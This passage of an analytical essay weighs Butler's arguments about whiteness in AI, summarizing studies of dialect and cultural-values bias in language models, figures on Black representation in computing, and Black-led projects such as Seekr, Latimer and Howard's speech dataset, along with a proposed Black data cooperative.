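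In the Drew lecture, Butler criticized technologists for treating discriminatory bias as "an unintended consequence of technological construction". This is a reasonable complaint about engineers who regard every failure as a glitch. It is less reasonable about fairness researchers, many of whom study who collects the data and who decides what to predict. They also use the term "representational harm" for damage caused by how a system portrays a group, and this concept covers some of what Butler means by whiteness.

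The two sides agree that technology isn't neutral, and both would have kept Williams out of jail. Butler says Gebru does similar work, and his Cambridge chapter cites a fairness paper about predicting reoffending. Unlike Katz, he doesn't ask anyone to abandon such work, but he thinks it leaves the larger job undone.

### How language models judge dialect

Researchers can test whether AI systems have a standard of speech. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) did so by adapting the matched-guise method, in which listeners judge a speaker who says the same thing in two dialects. Using prompts that didn't mention race, they gave language models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then measured which adjectives the models associated with each writer.

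Abdullah and Orji (2026) summarize the results in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. Most of the models associated African American English with traits more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since the 1930s. The models gave more favorable answers when the prompts named race, and training on human feedback widened the gap between these answers and those based on dialect. Hofmann's team also asked the models to decide hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard variety. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of the others.

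This is good evidence for Butler's view. Companies had trained their models not to express open prejudice, but a hidden prejudice about the proper way to speak remained.

Abdullah and Orji ran a similar test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Western, East Asian and Middle Eastern developers. They put each of 260 sentences into four varieties: Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then asked the models to describe each writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. The models used more negative adjectives for both African American English and Pidgin than for Standard American English. For a prospective neighbor, "shady" became 74% more likely with African American English, and "foreign" became 135% more likely with Pidgin.

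Those are the most extreme adjectives, and the average effects were small, only modestly larger than the differences the researchers found when they replaced dialect with something trivial, such as whether a person likes red or blue. But the direction was fairly consistent, and all ten models described roommates who used African American English more negatively.

Nigerian Standard English is harder for Butler to explain, because it attracted fewer negative adjectives than Standard American English. Its speakers share a nationality and race with Pidgin speakers, so hostility to Black speakers can't be the whole explanation. Abdullah and Orji conclude that prestige also matters. They also say that models penalize Nigerian Standard English among neighbors and roommates, but their averages don't support this well. Negative adjectives fell most in those two settings, and positive ones hardly changed.

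Butler could answer that he means a standard of speech, and that educated Nigerian English comes close to it. The models may also simply have favored tidy, formal text. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them, and the ones in Nigerian Standard English were more predictable to the tested models than the American ones.

Training data probably explains part of the pattern. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are also about 4% less accurate on it. The way people use a model can also increase the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models showed more bias when they compared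 matching tweets directly than when they rated each one separately.

### Whose values models express

Other researchers have compared models' answers on values surveys with those of people around the world. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) did this with five GPT models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' answers closely resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

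That is not very surprising, since OpenAI is an American company. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test with ten Chinese and ten American models. They used a 36-item questionnaire on moral values, which 517 Chinese and 515 American people had answered. They also used 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which had 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. Each model answered 20 times under each condition.

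All 20 models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, this tilt was only about a tenth smaller in models made in China. Questioning the models in Chinese, or telling them they were Chinese, also made little difference. The models differed most clearly from the Chinese respondents on care for others, homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment.

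Later findings are mixed. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), two DeepSeek models and GPT-5 stayed close to American answers whatever the prompt, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could move toward Chinese ones. But in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen matched Chinese values on every dimension.

The surveys may be part of the problem. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) again finds Western-looking answers, including from Chinese models and from a Saudi-Chinese model built for Arabic, but attributes them more to the usual test, ten questions in English, than to the training data. If that is right, the surveys may reveal less about how a model behaves in ordinary conversation than they seem to.

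### A norm or a headcount

The critic in Quillette objects to calling AI white because many of the people who make it are not. The most common surname on papers at a leading AI fairness conference in 2021 was Singh, and the critic writes that employment figures from India and China "would crush their argument". The rise of Chinese AI companies has made this objection stronger.

The reply is that whiteness in this argument is a norm that people of any race can maintain. An Indian call center worker who learns to sound American is upholding a standard she didn't set. Wright (2022), in *Race and AI*, summarizes a later paper in which Cave and Dihal make a similar point about portrayals of AI. They think more diversity would improve those portrayals but not fix them. The results from Haslett and colleagues also lend some support to this reply. All ten Chinese models answered more like Americans,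 even though the Chinese government requires the country's models to embody socialist values.

The reply defeats the headcount objection, but it doesn't show that "white" is the right name for the norm. Haslett and colleagues compared nations, and their American respondents were not all white. Tolerance of homosexuality and casual sex is a recent liberal position that many white Americans reject and Kant would have found appalling. On this evidence, the norm is American and liberal, which is not what Butler's protonormativity would predict, since its prototype is a straight white man.

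### What could count against the claim

If the race of the engineers can't count against Butler's claim, something else has to, or he is only offering a definition.

One useful test would compare how models rate African American English and nonstandard dialects spoken mostly by white people. If they rated both equally low, the standard would be about class or schooling. Hofmann and colleagues made a similar comparison with Appalachian English and concluded that a general tendency to rate dialects low did not explain their results. This favors Butler's view, but the models they tested are now old, so someone should repeat the test on current ones.

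Researchers could also compare models' answers on values with those of Black and white Americans who have similar schooling, incomes and politics. If the models' answers were consistently closer to those of the white respondents, Butler would have evidence that the national comparisons can't provide. If they were equally close to both groups' answers, models might still treat one culture's values as universal, but "whiteness" would be the wrong word for those values.

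## Whether Black communities should build their own AI

Butler's third claim is that Black people should make technology themselves, because otherwise they will always receive what he called "somebody else's future" in his conversation with Simon. The people who build a product decide what it is for, leaving others only the choice of whether to use it.

### Access, permission and a long revolt

In that interview, Mashaun Simon suggested that Black people have plenty of imagination but struggle with access and permission. Butler agreed about access. He credited Fallon Wilson with the observation that Black people often reach the internet through phones rather than computers. He added that coding and getting a fast, stable connection are both much harder on a phone. He thinks a laptop and a phone cost about the same but have different payment plans. He said less about permission, though he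 described his job as persuading Black people that they can change what is coming.

Butler suggests that churches open computer labs. Many churches have money, rooms and music equipment that go unused most of the week. A church could buy a couple of computers and have its younger members teach the older members. The idea has become more useful since the US government eliminated $2.75 billion in Digital Equity Act funding for devices and digital skills, a cut described in Telecompetitor's *Youngest poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet*. A church lab could produce programmers, though it couldn't train a large AI model.

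In the last chapter of his 2019 book, Butler considers four responses to oppression (love and peace, violent insurrection, assimilation and Afro-pessimism), then proposes "revolt spirituality". According to Jacob Boss's review, it has three principles: particularity, the integration of spirituality with technology, and intentionality. People would pursue it across generations, accumulating positions of power and physically dismantling unequal systems. Butler calls this an "upward apocalypse". He told Simon that people should live as if they already belonged to the future they want, even if only their grandchildren will see it.

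A plan on this scale is hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on impatience. It is also less separatist than it sounds, since accumulating positions of power might well include taking jobs at large companies such as Google and changing them from within.

### How far the figures support him

Black Americans are underrepresented in computing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 636,000 of the 6,711,000 Americans in computer and mathematical jobs in 2025 were Black, or 9.5%. Black workers held 12.7% of all jobs, so computing would need about 219,000 more Black workers to match that share. White workers also had a smaller share of computing jobs (62%) than of all jobs (76%), because Asian workers held a quarter of the computing jobs. The figures support what Butler says about Black exclusion, but they don't show that white people have excluded everyone else from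 the field.

The gap is wider in universities. The table uses 2025 figures from the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor’s Programs* and *Doctoral Programs*. The last column leaves out foreign students and students of unknown race.

| Computer science | Black students | Share of everyone | Share of residents of known race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled for a bachelor's | 10,184 | 6.0% | 8.6% |
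| Earned a bachelor's | 1,518 | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Enrolled for a doctorate | 210 | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Earned a doctorate | 14 | 0.7% | 2.6% |

For comparison, Black students earned 10.2% of all American bachelor's degrees in 2024–25 and 7.5% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Black Students Earned Less than Five Percent of Physics Bachelor’s Degrees Awarded*. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers only departments in institutions that grant doctorates, so it leaves out many historically Black colleges. Black students' share of enrollment is higher than their share of degrees, perhaps because more have started recently or because more leave before finishing. One year's figures aren't enough to tell which.

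The 14 doctorates matter most for AI because large laboratories hire many of their researchers from doctoral programs. Fourteen people are too few to staff one mid-sized research group.

The evidence about phones is weaker. AURN News' *The Internet Divide Is Bigger Than You Think* cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 71% of Black adults have broadband at home, compared with 81% of white adults, but 44% of Black adults are online almost constantly, compared with 37% of white adults. Pew's *Young adults, Hispanic adults, those with lower incomes* reports that 16% of all adults in a 2025 survey had a smartphone but no home broadband. An older Pew survey, which HispanicAd republished, put the figure at 17% for Black adults and 12% for white adults. It also found that 40% of Black adults and 42% of white adults had a smartphone, broadband, a computer and a tablet.

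Wilson therefore describes a real barrier for a minority of Black Americans, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap in degrees. These figures also don't show who decides what technology is for, and a Black engineer who builds it at a large company may have no say in that.

### How Seekr works

Seekr is Butler's own attempt to build an AI. He told Griese that it began in his dissertation as a geolocation device, meant to keep people connected to their spiritual center wherever they went. He then saw how easily it could become a chatbot. When he talked to the finished bot, he noticed it sounded like him. A friend suggested that it might be a Black AI, and Butler decided that it was.

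In 2022, Seekr was a complex dialogue tree, a program in which the designer writes the lines in advance and the user's replies determine which branch comes next. Conversations could differ, but users would notice repetition. Seekr told them at the start that the conversation was meant as a ritual, which fits Butler's view of spirituality as habit.

The questions drew mainly on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a group of parts with different fears and aims. A therapist might ask a client what an anxious part is trying to prevent. Butler likes the method because it doesn't treat inner conflicts as an illness. According to the App Store listing *Seekr bot*, the app can also switch to cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on habits of thought, or to narrative psychology, which works on the stories people tell about themselves.

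Seekr asks questions and leaves the answers to the user. Butler contrasted it with the bot in the app Shine, which told people what was going on with them and recommended something. He assumes that people already know everything about themselves and need time to listen. His slogan "precision over prediction" reflects the same preference. He had been working on a model that used past data to forecast what might happen, but came to think a machine should turn the data into a good question instead. He told Claremont School of Theology that his institute was also building image collections in which people label themselves, so that computer vision systems don't misidentify them.

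Leaving the answers to users protects them from a machine that confidently tells them false things about their lives. But people don't know everything about themselves, and someone with severe depression may answer every question with a false belief about their worth. Even a good question isn't enough help for someone in danger.

Butler says Seekr is Black because it draws on Black culture, tempos and ways of inhabiting a body. He wants Black users to feel that whoever is on the other end knows what it is like to live in a Black body. Software has no body, so only the people who wrote its lines could know this. A Black author wrote the lines in the dialogue tree, at least, which gives the claim some substance.

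Seekr was meant to meet a real need. Butler told Claremont that fewer than 4% of mental health practitioners were Black, too few to help if all Black people sought therapy. He hoped the app would lead users to therapists, local healers and Black businesses. A January 2026 copy of its App Store page listed subscriptions at $4.49 a month or $39.99 a year, far less than therapy costs, but showed only three ratings.

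In June 2026, RNS still presented Seekr as a current project. The Iliff AI Institute now describes Seekr as exploring generative AI, and has an open-source mental health agent called Introspect. Introspect retrieves passages from therapeutic literature to ground its replies and chooses among open-ended, reflective and resource-oriented conversations. It also escalates automatically when it detects a crisis, which addresses a weakness of simply asking questions. But a generative model can produce sentences that nobody has checked, so trust in the old Seekr shouldn't carry over to a new one.

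### Whether Seekr helps anyone

There appears to be no published evaluation of Seekr. Slides on the website of the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommend studying the short- and long-term effects of purpose-built therapy models, which conditions they help, and how safe they are. Seekr's makers haven't published answers to any of these questions.

A small pilot would be a start. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), measured depression and anxiety in 125 people at the start and end of two weeks. But without a comparison group, a study like this can't separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery, since people often seek help when they feel worst.

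A controlled trial deals with that problem. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Those who used it improved more. A trial of Seekr would need a third group to test Butler's main idea. Some Black participants would use Seekr, others would use a version with the same therapy but no Black identity, and the rest would wait. If the first two groups did equally well, any benefit would be due to the therapy rather than the chatbot's Black identity.

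### Who controls a Black-led AI

Another Black-led project, the chatbot Latimer, appeared in 2023, and its supporters nicknamed it "the Black GPT". Rolling Out's *Black-owned company, Latimer, creates ‘The Black GPT’ AI model* (2023) reports a partnership with Miles College, a historically Black college, and quotes the founder, John Pasmore, saying he wants people of all demographics to use it. According to the software company HubSpot, Latimer's makers trained it on Black history and culture but built it on Meta's Llama 2 model.

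Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, started with data instead. Its magazine, The Dig, describes a team that recorded Black voices around the country for use in developing technology. The team worked with Google and collected about 600 hours of speech. Google can use the recordings to improve its speech recognition, but Howard kept ownership of them and decides who else may use them.

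Latimer's team controls a finished product but started from another company's model. Howard controls data that companies lack and can't easily copy, which gives it more bargaining power, though Google still decides what its own products do. A Black-led group would be most independent if it owned both the data and the product and could replace the underlying model. It would still rely on chips that other companies design and make, but so do most AI companies and most governments.

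Black communities are in the weakest position when they rely entirely on AI that other people own. Refinery29's *I Spoke To Chat GPT's "Black Female Therapist"* describes a bot that offers therapy for Black users inside ChatGPT. OpenAI could change or remove the model at any time, and the bot's creators would have no say.

Black ownership doesn't guarantee Black users either. *Blackness and AI*, a chapter of the book *Technoskepticism*, describes BlackBird, a web browser that Black developers launched in 2008. They built it on Mozilla's software and customized Google's search to favor Black content. A search for "Black girls" returned entertainers and nonprofit groups, and no pornography. Many Black users rejected it anyway. Some found it insulting to suggest that Mozilla's ordinary browser wasn't good enough for them, and others saw it as a return to segregation.

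### Which Black voice

Anyone who builds a Black AI has to choose whose Blackness it will express. The Iliff AI Institute has a language model trained on more than 120 years of Black literature, with four voices, one each for the turn of the twentieth century, the early to middle twentieth century, the civil rights era, and the 1980s to the present. This is better than a single voice, but it divides Black people only by period, not by class, country or politics.

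*Blackness and AI* warns that Black developers tend to choose respectable material, such as art, literature and oral history, in the hope of uplifting people. It argues for data that also capture grief, lethargy and anger, because leaving these out erases some people's lives. Literature contains plenty of grief and anger, but a model trained on it will learn mostly from people who wrote and found publishers.

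Free Black Thought's *Launching FBT Voices Microsites!* announces an AI archive of "heterodox" Black thinkers, beginning with the political scientist Wilfred Reilly. The archive would probably answer a question about policing differently from Seekr, though both could fairly be called Black. In *An Alternative to ChatGPT is on the Way for the Black Community*, Huggins, who founded an educational AI company, told Johnson that a Black child in Canada is very different from one in the United States, Haiti or Jamaica.

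Butler can answer this objection better than most, because his principle of particularity favors many local systems over one Black standard. But each local system needs data, money and maintenance, which are harder for smaller communities to provide.

### Data as a body and an income

In his 2024 Georgetown essay, Butler proposes paying for all this through a scheme that the government wouldn't run. Black communities would pool the data their members produce, sell access to it, and share the proceeds as a Black universal basic income or as basic assets such as free internet, utilities and home repairs.

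His story begins after a court has ruled that a person's data is legally the same as their body. Iman, an artist, boards a train in Chicago by scanning their eyes, and a message reads "Covered by Chicago Black data". A new device buzzes to signal a coming payment whenever someone uses the wearer's data.

The essay's last part proposes using a blockchain, a record that many computers share so that no one can alter it unnoticed. Butler would create a token on it for each piece of data, as artists do for their work with non-fungible tokens, or NFTs. The record would show where the data went, and each resale would send a royalty back to the source. A decentralized autonomous organization, whose members govern it through rules written in software, could manage the pool.

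Treating data as part of the body in law works against the plan to pay people for their data. American law forbids people to sell their organs, so a court might forbid them to sell their data too. Butler partly avoids this problem by comparing data ownership to the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness, and license it without selling themselves.

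The technical problem is harder. A blockchain can show who owns a token, but it can't stop a buyer from copying the data and using the copy elsewhere. Enforcing the royalties would depend on contracts, audits and courts, which could also be used without a blockchain. A permanent record of where people's data went could itself expose those people.

Butler acknowledges that the necessary technology "does not readily exist at present" and that one person's data is "worth very little". He also concedes that blockchains can extend "data colonialism", in which companies turn more and more of life into something to sell, but he asks what would happen if people used these tools against it. He says Black capitalism isn't the key to Black liberation, but that people have to understand how money works while they live under capitalism.

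He doesn't estimate what anyone would receive. He does cite a valuation of the data market at $100.84 billion in 2022, which allows a rough calculation:

annual payment = market revenue × share paid out ÷ number of people

Suppose sellers paid out every dollar and had no costs.

| Who shares the money | People | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | $13 |
| Everyone in the United States | 333 million | $303 |
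| Black Americans only | 48 million | $2,101 |

Even in the last row, the payment is only $175 a month, assuming nobody else's data earns anything. The figures are also too high, because the valuation comes from a report on the data and analytics technology market, which includes much more than payments for personal data. Real payments would be a small fraction of these. By comparison, Butler puts the wealth gap between Black and white Americans at $983,000 in 2023.

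Pooling helps more with shared goods than with income. At $13 each, a neighborhood of 20,000 people would have about $250,000 a year, enough to keep a recreation center open. Butler described a similar idea to Griese, in which communities use pooled data to pay for a park. Rare data might also bring in far more than the average, as Howard's recordings could. A community with data that companies need should probably negotiate a license for it rather than wait for royalties on every click.

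### Surveillance under new owners

Butler objects that companies and governments make money from Black people's data mainly by watching them and marking their neighborhoods as criminal. Yet in his imagined Chicago, facial recognition guards the improved Black neighborhoods against unwanted visitors and surveyors who have tried to do harm. Sidewalks read people's biological signatures to adjust to their posture, and a "data shadow" stores each person's transactions and reproduces their movements.

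Ownership would let residents decide how long to keep the images, refuse to give them to the police, and vote to remove the cameras. That is much more control than Robert Williams had when Detroit police jailed him over a false match.

But a visitor to the neighborhood owns no share of the system and hasn't agreed to it. If it mistakes him for someone dangerous, it doesn't help him that residents own the cameras. Residents could also misuse the system against one another, since a jealous husband or a local official may be more interested in a woman's movements than a distant company is. Butler's essay doesn't include limits on collection, a way to appeal or a penalty for misuse, all of which would protect people no matter who owned the cameras.

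### Reform and refusal

The best argument for reforming the large laboratories is their reach. If OpenAI or Google improved how its models treat African American English, every Black user would benefit at once, including those who will never hear of Seekr. Outside audits have already forced companies to fix facial analysis software. Reform also covers systems people can't choose, such as a bank's lending software. But the company remains in charge and can drop an improvement when it becomes inconvenient. Howard's arrangement suggests a middle course, in which a Black institution sets the terms on which it supplies what a company needs.

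*Blackness and AI* argues for refusal, through an approach it calls Afro-skepticism. Before adopting a technology, people would pause, ask whether their community had been given a chance to decline it, and find out how companies would use their data. The chapter doesn't rule out Black AI, and it praises artists who are making it. But it sees little evidence that technical solutions help Black communities with long-standing inequality, and it argues that inclusion merely brings in new people to run an oppressive system.

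Their most disturbing example is a TikTok video about George Stinney Jr., whom South Carolina executed in 1944, when he was 14. An AI-generated Black child tells the story as if he were Stinney, in smooth, standard English with no trace of the rural South. Neither more accurate speech nor a Black owner would have made the video acceptable, and it would have been better not to make it.

This is a serious challenge to Butler, who told Griese that technology is something "we cannot avoid". The chapter also borrows Neil Selwyn's argument that Black people who stay away from digital technology don't all lack access to it, and may be responding sensibly to racism, surveillance or content irrelevant to their lives.

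Refusal works best when people can stop using a technology themselves. They can delete a chatbot, but refusing a police camera requires a law. In Butler's story, Iman's mother, Ms. Stone, distrusts the new world and refuses most of its devices, and her neighbors help her manage without them. A real data collective would have to decide whether someone like her could keep her data out of the pool and still share in the benefits it funded.
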